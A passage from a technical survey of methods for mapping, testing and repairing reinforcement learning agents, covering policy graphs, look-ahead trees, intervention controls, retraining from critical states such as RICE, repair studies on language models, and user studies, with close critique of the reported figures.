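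They recorded 120,000 game states from networks trained to play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, along with the activity of each network's last hidden layer. They reduced this activity to two dimensions with t-SNE, added the network's value estimate as a third, and clustered the points. They modified k-means so that a state joins a cluster only if the states just before and after it in the game are also close to the cluster's centre. Without this change, the states in one continuous manoeuvre could be split across several clusters.

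Zahavy and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and compared the resulting graphs on four criteria: how well the graph's values match the network's, how compact the clusters are, how rarely the agent moves between them, and how predictable its next cluster is. They chose the graph that ranked highly on all four. None of 10,000 graphs with random clusters did better, but random clusters are easy to beat. Because the true values were unknown, the first criterion used the network's own estimates, so a graph could match them closely and still have the wrong values for the game.

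In Breakout, the agent first digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall, staying within one group of clusters until the tunnel is finished. It then keeps the ball above the bricks. Late in the game, when few bricks are left, the agent enters a harmful loop, revisiting the same states while the ball bounces in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks. Zahavy and colleagues found this loop by colouring the map according to time, before they built the automatic graph.

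To keep the graph readable, they also removed edges with a probability below 0.1. This is risky when the aim is to find failures. If the robot skidded on 8% of its crossings, the edge from the bridge to the skid would have a probability of 0.08 and would be removed. The graph would then have no route to a fall, so the robot would appear perfectly safe.

In one experiment, Zahavy and colleagues used the graph to decide when an agent should hand control back to a person. They built the graph from 100 games and estimated its edges twice, once from the best games and once from the worst. They then followed 60 new games and ejected the agent as soon as its moves fitted the worst games better than the best ones. Games without an ejection scored 36% above the overall average in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman.

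Nobody took over in the ejected games, so these figures measure how well the method sorts good games from bad, not how much an intervention would gain. The warning may also come too late. The robot's successful and failed runs are identical until it leaves the bridge, so the method would give a warning only once the robot was skidding.

### Abstract policy graphs

Zahavy and colleagues still had to look at game images to work out what each cluster meant. In Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graphs, each region is described exactly by the state's features. Their algorithm, APG Gen, takes as input the agent's policy, a learned value function, and recorded transitions whose features are either true or false.

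1. It discards every transition in which the recorded action differs from the one the agent would take now.
2. It puts the remaining transitions into one group per action.
3. For each group, it calculates how much each feature affects the value of the states.
4. It finds the group and feature with the largest effect, and splits that group into states where the feature is true and states where it is false.
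5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no effect is larger than a threshold $\epsilon$.
6. It counts the moves between the final groups to get the edges, with an extra node for the end of an episode.

The discarding step makes the training log usable. Single transitions stay valid even when the outcome of a logged episode may be out of date, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever version of the agent took it. But the mix of states in each group may still reflect how earlier versions of the agent behaved, which would affect the edge probabilities because they are averages over that mix.

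For the importance of feature $f$ in group $c$, Topin and Veloso use

$$I_f(c)=(q_{f0}-q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here $p_{f1}$ is the share of the group's states in which the feature is true and $q_{f1}$ is their average value, while $p_{f0}$ and $q_{f0}$ are the same for the states in which it is false. The algorithm ignores the sign when it compares features. Suppose the robot's network outputs "forward" both on the bridge and in the skid, so one group contains 1,000 visits to the bridge and 200 to the skid. The average value is 5 when the feature "skidding" is false and −10 when it is true, so the feature's importance is $15\sqrt{(5/6)(1/6)}\approx5.6$. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm splits the group.

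Rare features fare worse. If 1% of the states in a group have ice on the bridge, and ice lowers the value by 8, the importance is

$$8\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}\approx0.80$$

With a threshold of 1, the algorithm doesn't split this group, so the icy states are averaged in with the rest. At that threshold, it splits on a feature worth 8 points only if the feature is true in at least 1.6% of the group.

A feature can change the value by more than $\epsilon$ even when no importance exceeds $\epsilon$, although Topin and Veloso write that such a change isn't expected. The ice changes the value by eight times $\epsilon$. The problem also affects common features, because the square root is never larger than 0.5. A feature that is true in half the states and worth 1.9 points has an importance of 0.95, so the method doesn't split on it either. Anyone using the method to look for rare faults should also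 check the plain difference in value, with enough states on both sides to trust it.

The formula also considers one feature at a time. Suppose a robot gets stuck whenever exactly one of two doors is open, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither door by itself changes the average value, so both have an importance of 0 and the algorithm does not detect that their combination matters.

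Topin and Veloso tested the method on an artificial production task called PrereqWorld. The agent has to make a particular item, which may require other items first, and making an item usually uses up its ingredients. Each feature records whether the agent has a certain item. In one example, a node contains all the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the agent's action is to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 are exactly the ingredients of item 1, so a person who knows the task can confirm that the agent has learned this rule.

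They first checked whether the graph identifies which features matter in a given state. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. Graphs built from 10% of the non-terminal states correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time, and graphs built from 80% did so 98.7% of the time. These figures would be easier to judge with a baseline, because if only one feature in ten mattered in a typical state, calling every feature unimportant would be right 90% of the time.

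The second test was to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead, which relies on the Markov assumption. In tasks without randomness, the predictions were consistently correct. In tasks with randomness, accuracy fell gradually as the predictions reached further ahead. Topin and Veloso conclude that the assumption is reasonable and attribute the decline to averaging over the states in each node. This is the same error as in the example of the merged corridor and bridge, but here it recurs at every step.

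Finally, they measured graph size on tasks with 32 to 1,073,741,824 states. Each added item doubled the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. This is the best evidence that a policy-level explanation can stay readable in a very large state space. But they built each graph from transitions covering half of the non-terminal states, or about 268 million transitions for the largest task. Running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions and, at worst, with the square of the number of features.

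PrereqWorld suits the method unusually well because its features are naturally true or false, whereas someone would first have to convert a speed or a camera image into such features. The algorithm also assumes a deterministic policy. The policies in these tests came from value iteration, which calculates exact values from a complete model, so the tests did not expose the method to a critic's errors. An inaccurate critic would distort the importance of every feature, and therefore the boundaries of the regions.

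### Reward and risk in each region

A reader who sees the edges of a policy graph knows where the agent goes, but not necessarily which regions are dangerous. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, add this information to the graphs of McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*. They train two extra critics on the finished agent's behaviour. One estimates future task reward, and the other estimates future safety violations:

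$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\geq0}\gamma^{t}c_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of breaking a safety rule at step $t$. The method averages both estimates over the states in each region and prints the averages on the graph.

If a fall counts as 1 and there is no discounting, the robot's risk is 0.2 at the junction, 0.2 on the bridge and 1 in the skid, the same values the matrix formula gave. With a discount factor of 0.9, the junction's risk drops to 0.16, because the fall comes two steps after the right turn. A discounted risk is no longer a probability, and dangers further ahead count for less.

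These critics learn from individual states, so their estimates don't depend on the Markov assumption between regions or accumulate errors from edge to edge. However, averaging causes the same problem as before, so the merged corridor and bridge would still get a risk of 0.1.

Shefin and colleagues also use the graph to stress-test agents by forcing them to take harmful actions in states with high estimated risk. They measured how well the graphs describe several versions of an agent that steers around obstacles to a goal, over about 2,000 timesteps and five graphs per version. The action column shows the share of the agent's actions that the graph predicted correctly. The other two columns show normalised errors, so lower is better.

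| Agent | Action match | Risk error | Task reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Plain agent under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| With a safety policy trained against an adversary | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| With a safety policy trained from demonstrations | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Task and safety learned together | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The paper's introduction claims "less than 33.5% error in risk estimation, even under adversarial attacks". The error is that low for only one of the five agents, and it is 43.1% for the plain agent under attack. For the three agents with safety training, the graph predicts the wrong action about two-thirds of the time. A developer could still use the graph to decide which regions to look at first, but shouldn't rely on its risk numbers or expect the agent to follow its edges.

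When a separate safety policy can overrule the agent's task policy, the graph also marks which of the two makes the decision in each region. This label was right 94.7% of the time for the agent whose safety policy was trained from demonstrations. But the task policy made most of that agent's decisions, so labelling every region "task policy" would also have scored well. For the agent whose safety policy was trained adversarially, the label was right only 59.2% of the time.

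### Training agents for clearer graphs

A graph can have low fidelity because the policy changes its action so often between neighbouring states that no small set of regions can capture it. *ATA* (2025), short for "Abstract-Train-Abstract", addresses this by changing the agent. It starts from the finding that graphs with larger clusters tend to have higher fidelity, so it trains the agent on an abstracted version of the states, which makes larger clusters possible. It then clusters these states so that all the states in a cluster have the same action.

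*Formal verification of probabilistic deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a related method for training on abstracted states. The method divides a continuous state space into a finite number of units and trains the policy on those units. Its purpose is to calculate guarantees about the policy, which is much easier with finitely many cases.

ATA's graphs had up to 26.63% higher fidelity than those of the best earlier methods, while the agents earned competitive rewards. That figure is from the most favourable comparison, so the typical gain is presumably smaller. ATA also can't explain an agent that is already trained and deployed.

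A policy graph should predict how the agent moves between regions as well as which actions it takes. If the robot had a single action, "drive on", for both the right turn and the forward move, a cluster containing the junction and the bridge would predict every action correctly, but the graph would still have half the robots leaving the cluster after one step. Anyone using a graph to trace the routes to a failure should therefore also test its edges, for example by comparing predicted and actual regions several steps ahead on new rollouts.

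### Looking ahead from one state

All the Markov errors in this section come from grouping states into regions. An analyst with a simulator can avoid grouping by giving up the view of the whole policy. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that builds a tree of possible futures from one chosen state. Each node is a single state, so SPOT doesn't average over the states in a region. At each node, it samples 100 actions from the policy and creates a branch for each distinct action, labelled with the number of times it was sampled. It then simulates each distinct action once and repeats the process from the resulting states, to a depth of three decisions. Each node can also store the critic's value estimate and the reward received.

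A program then compares the most likely path with the one that begins with the second most likely action, and summarises the comparison for an operator as "trust", "watch" or "intervene". For the robot, the network gives a left turn at the junction a probability of 0.02, so a tree built from 100 samples there would have about an 87% chance of including one. The left branch would lead through the corridor and the lanes to the goal, so an operator could see an alternative that the agent never takes.

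Simulating each action only once is a serious weakness in a random environment. On the bridge, four trees in five would show the robot reaching the goal, with no sign that it can skid. The count on that branch would be 100 out of 100, which means only that the agent is certain to go forward, but an operator could mistake it for certainty about the outcome. Simulating each action several times would fix this but make the tree larger. With four actions, a tree of depth three already has up to 84 nodes below the root.

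Gozlan and Goldman demonstrate SPOT on an agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction and chooses between four signal phases every five seconds. They placed a broken-down vehicle on one approach, too far back for the sensors to detect the queue behind it. Two decisions after the breakdown, the agent strongly favoured its current phase. SPOT recommended intervening, because another phase led to a lower expected waiting time. Fifty decisions later, with the road still blocked, SPOT recommended trusting the agent. SHAP, which explains a decision by the features behind it, did not reveal the growing congestion because the sensor readings looked normal.

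This shows that simulated consequences can reveal a problem missing from the agent's observation, but only if the simulator includes that problem. Here, the broken-down vehicle was part of the simulation. An operator on a real street would need a model that already included the accident. A single scenario also can't show how often SPOT would give false alarms, or whether following its advice would have shortened the queue.

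Three decisions cover only 15 seconds of traffic, so SPOT can't find the long loops or distant failures that a policy graph can. Gozlan and Goldman propose building trees from critical states in different parts of the state space and combining them into a summary of the whole policy, but they haven't implemented this. Meanwhile, an analyst could use a policy graph to find a suspicious region, then build SPOT trees from several of its states. This would show whether the route to failure is real or only appears because the graph groups states together.

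## Testing the regions found and repairing the agent

A region on the map is only a hypothesis about the agent. The map may predict the agent's behaviour badly, or the region may appear under one random seed and vanish under another. The method may be unable to recognise faults, or the agent may already be doing the best it can in the region. An analyst can check for these errors in that order to avoid running thousands of rollouts to correct the agent in a region that disappears when she changes a setting.

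### Prediction on fresh rollouts

The analyst runs the agent from starting states that she didn't use to build the map and predicts each action from the region the agent is in. The share of correct predictions is the map's fidelity. To interpret it, she needs to compare it with a simple baseline, such as always predicting the agent's most common action. If the agent drives forward in 90% of states and the map correctly predicts 92% of its actions, the map avoids only (92 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 20% of the baseline's errors. xSRL's accuracy of 94.7% in labelling one agent's decisions had the same weakness.

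She should also predict where the agent goes. If the map puts the probability of skidding on the bridge at 0.2, the robot should skid about 175 to 225 times in 1,000 new crossings.

High fidelity doesn't show that a region is suboptimal. Fidelity measures how well the description matches the agent's behavior, without considering the reward the agent could have received. A map with one region per state predicts the robot's every move, whether or not the robot acts optimally.

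Researchers who study critical states also use "fidelity" for another test, which the survey by Cheng and colleagues describes as common. They disturb the agent at the steps that an explanation marks as critical, for example with random actions, and check whether the reward falls. Choosing at random at the junction would lower a perfect robot's average from 7 to (7 + 5) / 2 = 6, but raise the actual robot's average from 4 to 5.5. A large fall therefore suggests that the agent was acting well at that step.

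The same caution applies to regions that predict failure. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) looked for phrases that mark failing answers by language models trained with reinforcement learning. For a small model on school mathematics, answers that contained the phrases were right 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. This comparison used later training steps than those the phrases came from, so luck in selecting the phrases can't explain the difference. But the phrases might mark hard questions. For nearly half of the questions with a failed answer, another attempt by the same model was correct, which is better evidence of a fault.

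### Stability

Next, the analyst rebuilds the map with new random seeds, new samples of rollouts and different clustering settings, and each time compares the states in the suspicious regions. If 100 of 1,000 states are in suspicious regions on one map, 80 on another, and 60 on both, the overlap is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 8 states, for an overlap of 0.05.

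If a region disappears when the clustering is rerun with a new seed, it is probably not worth pursuing, because only the map has changed and the agent is the same. Retraining with a new seed, however, produces a different agent that may have different faults, so a region that disappears after retraining can still be a real fault of the first agent.

Xu and colleagues made one such check when they compared methods for finding failures. They counted the groups of failures that each method covered, and repeated the count for every number of clusters from 2 to 40. DREAMTEST covered the most groups at almost every number, so its lead doesn't depend on choosing a particular number of clusters.

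A stable map can still be wrong. If the robot's critic wrongly assigns the left turn a value of −0.5, every clustering of the critic's estimates will show the junction as harmless.

### Planted defects

To test whether the method can detect faults, the analyst damages a policy in a known place and runs the whole procedure on it. The easiest way to damage the policy is to add a small program that replaces the agent's action in chosen states. The analyst then checks whether the map flags those states, and how many other regions it flags in the undamaged agent.

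Suppose she takes a perfect robot and makes it drive forward on the bridge. The value gap there is now 1, but the robot still turns left at the junction and never visits the bridge. A method that collects states only from rollouts starting at the junction will miss this defect, however well it scores and groups them. The test therefore also checks how a method chooses states.

The analyst needs to plant more than one defect to estimate how reliably the method detects them. Even if the analyst plants 20 and the method finds 15, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The defects should also vary in size, in how often the agent encounters them and in how much they reduce its reward.

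Replacing actions creates defects with abrupt boundaries, which may be easier to find than natural ones. It also leaves the agent's critic unchanged, so the critic still evaluates the undamaged agent. The analyst can retrain the critic, or create a more natural defect by training an agent without experience of one region. With the second option, she has to measure the loss in performance, because she doesn't know in advance what the agent will do in that region.

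A known better policy can serve a similar purpose. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* introduces a method, RICL, that uses a language model to work out which actions deserve credit. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a policy $\pi$ improved in this way differs from the original policy $\pi_0$ in each state:

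$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

The peaks of this measure matched the peaks for a ground-truth policy. But the measure can also flag harmless differences. At the junction, the actual robot's network gives the left turn a probability of 0.02, so if a perfect robot's network gave it 0.98, the difference would be 5.4 bits. At $s_3$, both lanes are equally good, but the difference would still be 1 bit if the perfect robot's network gave the upper lane a probability of 1.

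### Interventions and controls

The analyst now changes what the agent does in the suspicious region.

1. She uses one set of rollouts to choose a better action, or a short sequence of actions, for the region.
2. She forces this change in fresh rollouts and compares the return with ordinary rollouts from the same starting states.
3. She repeats both steps in 19 random regions with about the same number of states and visits.
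4. She checks whether the suspicious region gained more than the random ones.

If the suspicious region is no different from the others, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gain. The random regions matter because almost any agent will improve a little somewhere if an analyst tries enough alternatives. Remman and Lekkas did not compare their two corrections in Mountain Car with corrections in random regions.

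For the robot, forcing a left turn at the junction recovers the full loss of 3. On the bridge, one forced change isn't enough, as the one-step test showed, so the analyst has to force "back" and then "left".

Testing many regions produces false alarms. If the analyst tests 40 harmless regions at the 5% level, an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 will look faulty. If the tests are independent, she has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. She could use a stricter level of 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 for each region, but this takes more rollouts. She could also retest the flagged regions on new rollouts at the 5% level, which would leave 0.1 false alarms on average.

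### Correcting the agent with its own rules

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIBLE, a method that uses interventions to find an agent's weaknesses and correct them. LEGIBLE starts by learning rules that describe what the agent already does. It records 600 episodes and estimates which features matter for each choice. A standard rule-learning algorithm then finds conditions under which the agent takes or avoids an action. LEGIBLE keeps rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.

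Next, it extends each rule to related situations using hand-written metamorphic relations. In Pac-Man, for example, one agent had learned not to go north when there was a wall and no food to the north. Rotating this rule gives equivalent rules for east, south and west. If enforcing the rotated rules raises the reward, the agent had learned the right decision for one direction but not reliably for the others.

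Tappler and colleagues tested five policies in each of six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments. They ran 250 episodes for each set of rules in Pac-Man and 100 in driving, and counted a weakness if the reward rose significantly at the 5% level. They compared LEGIBLE with two controls, one that forced or blocked random actions in 3% of states and one that enforced random rules with similar lengths and feature values.

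| Environments | Random actions | Random rules | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Pac-Man levels | 0–2% | 0–4% | 8–16% |
| Highway | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Highway, fast version | 7% | 20% | 12% |
| Merging | 9% | 24% | 16% |
| Intersection | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| Roundabout | 1% | 6% | 11% |

The figures are the share of tests that found a weakness. LEGIBLE clearly beat both controls in Pac-Man, but random rules found weaknesses more often in three of the five driving environments. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not suit those environments, or that the policies have other kinds of fault. On the highway, LEGIBLE found weaknesses in 5% of about 91 tests per policy, which chance alone could produce at that significance level. The tests also share one estimate of the agent's normal reward, so if that estimate happened to be low, many harmless rules would look useful at once.

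To improve the policies, Tappler and colleagues added the useful sets of rules one at a time and kept each set that raised the average reward. They enforced the rules while the agent ran and did not retrain it. The average reward rose from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6 in the original Pac-Man level, from 48.1 to 193.8 on the fast highway, and only from 11.5 to 12.7 on the intersection. Training the original policies for twice as long gave average rewards of 1,552.4, 74.3 and 11.7, respectively, so longer training did not match the larger gains in Pac-Man and on the highway.

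LEGIBLE can only extend decisions that the agent already makes somewhere. For example, if a robot took the bridge wherever it had the choice, the rules would never recommend a corridor.

### Overrides and backup policies

An override needs a reliable way to recognise the region. *RetraQ* (2026) adjusts a robot's actions only near stored "fork states", which it detects from 16 joint measurements. It used only three of its four fork states because the fourth scored 0.446 on a held-out test where guessing scores 0.5, and the robot's actions varied too little near that state.

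A developer can instead hand control to a backup policy in the region, but it is difficult to decide when to hand it back. If a backup takes over on the robot's bridge, moves the robot back to the junction and then returns control, the original policy turns right again and starts the endless loop described earlier. If the backup keeps control until the episode ends, the robot earns 6 from the bridge. The developer therefore has to test the two policies together, since each can work well alone but fail when combined.

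### Retraining from critical states

Retraining can remove the fault from the policy itself. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) restarts training partly from critical states, which it finds with a mask network. At each step, this network either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. It is trained on the agent's reward plus a small bonus for every replacement, so it learns to randomise the steps where doing so loses little reward. RICE treats the steps that the network is least likely to randomise as the most critical.

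RICE then trains the agent further with PPO. With probability $p$, it runs the original agent, finds the most critical state in that run and starts a new episode there. Otherwise, the episode begins at a normal starting state. Starting from a critical state requires a simulator that can restore it. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

One of the method's two important assumptions about the original agent is that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own. The robot's junction breaks this assumption, because a random choice there is worth 5.5 and the robot's choice is worth 4. The mask network would randomise the action at the junction and mark the junction as unimportant. Randomising the action on the bridge lowers the reward, so RICE would choose the bridge as the critical state.

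The other assumption concerns coverage:

$$\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)}\leq C$$

Here $d(s)$ measures how often a policy visits a state, giving less weight to later visits, and $C$ is a constant. The agent must already visit every state on the best route, even if it acts badly there. The robot never visits the corridor, so no finite $C$ is large enough. If the robot turned left on 2% of its visits to the junction, $C$ would be about 50.

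Cheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining loss that grows with this ratio. They argue that critical states give a tighter limit than random ones, but their argument also assumes that a better policy covers the best route at least as well as a worse one. They justify this assumption with a two-state example, but it isn't true in general. The actual robot earns 4 and visits only the first state on the best route, while a robot that turned left and wasted five steps in the corridor would earn 2 and visit every state on that route.

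The experiments are more persuasive. They include a control that applies the same retraining from randomly chosen states in the agent's runs:

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical states only | RICE with random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
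| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Evading malware detection | 42.2% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |

RICE did best on every task. On the first four, which are simulated robots, random states produced 86% to 94% of RICE's gain, so the explanation added little. On the other four, random states produced less than half of RICE's gain, and in network defence they made the agent worse. The support for using the explanation to choose states comes from these four tasks, though the malware scores vary by about 8 percentage points between repetitions.

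Retraining only from critical states reduced the reward in driving and network defence. A separate malware experiment suggests why. The original agent evaded detection in 33.8% of runs. After training only from critical states, it succeeded in 50.8% of runs that began in those states but in only 36.2% of runs from normal starts, so testing the repair only from critical states would have greatly overestimated it. Training on a mix of both kinds of start raised success from normal starts to 58.4%, and adding the novelty bonus raised it to 68.2%.

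RICE also helped Cheng and colleagues find a fault that was in the reward rather than in any region. The malware agent kept repeating one action, but the mask network rated only the first use as important. This led them to discover that the reward compared each new detection score with the score at the start of the episode instead of the previous score. After they corrected this and enlarged the intermediate rewards, newly trained agents evaded detection 72.0% of the time, more than RICE had achieved with the old reward.

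RICE fails when coverage is very poor. Cheng and colleagues trained a Mountain Car agent that stayed stuck near its starting point, and RICE worked no better on it than the novelty bonus alone. They also acknowledge that the agent may already act optimally in a critical state, in which case extra training there is wasted, and they suggest filtering out such states in future work.

Later methods changed how the developer finds the critical states. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025) describes the agent's runs in words and uses a language model to pick the critical states. The model also suggests better actions, which replace the agent's during retraining, and assigns extra rewards. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on tasks from Pong to simulated robots. However, the suggested actions are stored in a lookup table. In a task with continuous joint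 angles, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the table needs some way of matching similar states. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) uses masks while several agents are still learning and lets them share the critical states they find. This may improve training, but it doesn't test a finished agent's map.

### Tests on language models

The repair tests so far used games, simulated robots, driving simulators and security tasks. Researchers have run related tests on language models, where a state is the text already written. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) take a failed answer, ask the model to find its first mistake and train it on new continuations from just before that point. As a control, they restart from random steps instead.

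They call a state improvable if some action has a one-step advantage of at least a threshold $\tau$. If a share $p$ of the visited states is improvable, then in their theory training that starts only in those states needs $p^2$ times as many samples, or a hundredth as many when $p=0.1$. The robot's bridge doesn't count as improvable under this definition until the developer repairs the junction.

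Restarting from the suspected mistake gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks for one model and six for another. Random restarts did about as well as ordinary training. To check the suspected mistakes in coding tasks, Samanta and colleagues compared them with those identified by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the restarts came at or before the mistake that Opus identified. At least one of four continuations was correct 28.7% of the time for these restarts, compared with 16.3% for later ones. Finding the right place to restart therefore matters, although the reference mistakes were themselves chosen by a model.

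Developers can also repair a model with new training data. Wang and Chen searched existing training text for their failure phrases, trained the original model on 35 million tokens of the results and repeated the reinforcement learning. Their control used the same amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1". Training on the targeted text gave better results than the control in 10 of 11 settings. In one setting, the gain on school mathematics was 2.0 percentage points. Most settings had only one training seed, and scores vary by about one point between seeds, so the consistent improvement across settings is more convincing than any single gain.

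They also measured the marked states again. The number of answers containing "the inverse of A" rose from 56 to 2,219, and their success rate rose from 0% to 49.9%. Some of this improvement may not be repair, because the phrase may now appear in easier questions too. The number of answers containing "Let's recheck" rose from 591 to 2,166, but their success rate rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. A higher overall score wouldn't mean that the model had learned to recover after this phrase.

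Some of this work studies language-model agents, which act through tools or software. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) starts computer-use agents in states where something has already gone wrong. Training on 8,577 verified recoveries helped much more than training on successful runs of the same workflows. The retrained model, starting from errors made by the agent Kimi-K3, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 16.6% of tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. *RICE-PO* (2026), which is unrelated to RICE, trains search agents on alternative continuations from the points where they are most uncertain. Both studies start from individual errors or decision points rather than regions of a policy map.

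*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) comes closer to testing a whole region, although its subject is a robot. A coding agent writes a program to correct one group of failures and tries it on a few examples. If the program works, the coding agent tests it from more starting states in the same group, because a correction that works only on the first few examples isn't good evidence about the group.

### Remaking the map after a repair

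Each repair changes the agent, so the old map no longer describes it. Suppose the developer corrects only the robot's right turn at the junction:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junction | 4 | 7 |
| Value of going forward on the bridge | 5 | 5 |
| Value of going back from the bridge | 3 | 6 |
| One-step advantage of going back | −2 | +1 |
| Visits to the bridge in 1,000 rollouts from the junction | 1,000 | 0 |

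For this robot, going back is now the better action on the bridge. The robot still goes forward if someone places it there, but this no longer appears in rollouts from the junction. The developer has to collect states again, including some from the old problem regions, and recalculate the scores before choosing the next repair.

Retraining can also damage behaviour elsewhere, because one network makes all the decisions. Suppose a repair raises the return by 3 in 95% of episodes and lowers it by 20 in the other 5%. The average return rises by 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 1.85, which hides the new fault. As well as checking the overall average, the developer should compare returns in every region before and after the repair, using the same starting states.

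Such losses may occur even in ordinary training. When Xu and colleagues re-ran the logged parking tests, the agent failed 20 that it had previously passed. Some of these failures may be due to chance, but a developer who retested only the old failures would have missed all 20.

A later change can also undo a repair. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), which improves the software around language-model agents, describes a repair that disappeared, after which the affected task went untested for more than ten rounds of changes. Developers can prevent this by keeping starting states from every repaired region in a permanent test set and testing the agent from them after each change.

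## Whether people understand the agent better

A map of an agent's faults is useful only if its readers understand it. After reading the robot's map, an operator should know that the robot turns the wrong way at the junction and may skid on the bridge. Researchers can test this understanding by showing people an explanation and then giving them questions or a task, but the usual tasks measure quite different things.

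### What a user study can measure

| What people do | A good answer about the robot | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | "It will turn right at the junction." | that turning right is a mistake |
| Choose the better or safer agent | "The repaired robot is safer." | which decision made it safer |
| Identify the agent's goal | "It gets rewarded for reaching the far side." | where it goes wrong on the way |
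| Find a known fault | "It should turn left at the junction." | whether it has other faults |
| Rate their satisfaction or trust | "I understand this robot, 6 out of 7." | possibly all of the above |

Predicting the next action is the easiest of these to test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a researcher only has to sample the agent's action in a set of states, but that the result may have little practical value. The score also depends heavily on which states the researcher picks. If an agent acts sensibly in 95% of them, someone who always predicts the sensible action will score 95% and be wrong about every fault. To learn whether people understand the faults, the researcher has to ask about states where the agent acts badly and report those answers separately.

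The same paper proposes goal identification as an alternative. Researchers train several agents with different reward functions, and people have to work out which goal each agent pursues. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses this task to compare explanation methods. The task requires people to understand more than one decision, but it doesn't test whether they can find faults, because an agent can have the same goal with or without a fault, as the robot does before and after its repair.

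Ratings of trust are even harder to interpret, because a good explanation of a bad agent should lower trust. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration" task, in which people watch paired clips of an agent's original policy and a readable substitute, then rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. The ratings can show whether people trust the two policies to a similar degree. Showing that this trust is calibrated would also require comparing the ratings with how well each policy plays.

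### Predicting actions

McCalmon, Le and colleagues introduced CAPS graphs in 2022, and Liu and colleagues extended the work in 2023 with two user studies. In the first, 163 crowd workers saw a still picture from Mountain Car, and most also saw a graph of the agent's policy. They had to say which region of the graph matched the picture and what the car would do next. They learned the answer to the first question before they answered the second.

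| Graph | People | Correct region | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's method | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but the results table has 70% and 16%. CAPS is clearly ahead in both. It is less clear what the study shows about CAPS's regions, because only the CAPS graph described them in words. Topin and Veloso's graph had no labels, and only one of 39 people found the correct region on it. The labels may explain most of the difference.

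The group without a graph did far worse than chance, since guessing among the car's three actions would be right about a third of the time. The agent often drives away from the goal to gain speed, so most people probably made the same natural mistake of expecting it to drive toward the goal. Almost any hint about the agent's strategy should therefore help in Mountain Car.

In the second study, about 50 students rated their confidence before and after using an interactive version of CAPS. In Mountain Car, confidence rose for 48% of them and fell for 18%. In a simple grid world, it rose for 29% and fell for 20%. Neither result matches the 68.2% increase in the abstract. The study also had no comparison group, so some students may have become more confident just by spending time on the task.

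Participants' initial confidence was a poor predictor of whether they answered correctly. In the grid world, 31 people started at the highest confidence level, but only 55% of them correctly answered how many steps the agent would take. All nine people who started at the second-lowest level answered correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident people relied on their own idea of the task and didn't consult the graph.

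*ATA*, which trains agents to be easier to describe, reports that it improved users' predictions by 35.7% on average. The abstract doesn't specify whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. If users started at 50% accuracy, a relative increase would bring them to 68%, and an increase in percentage points to 86%. Training on abstracted states may also make the agent's behaviour more regular, which could account for some of the gain.

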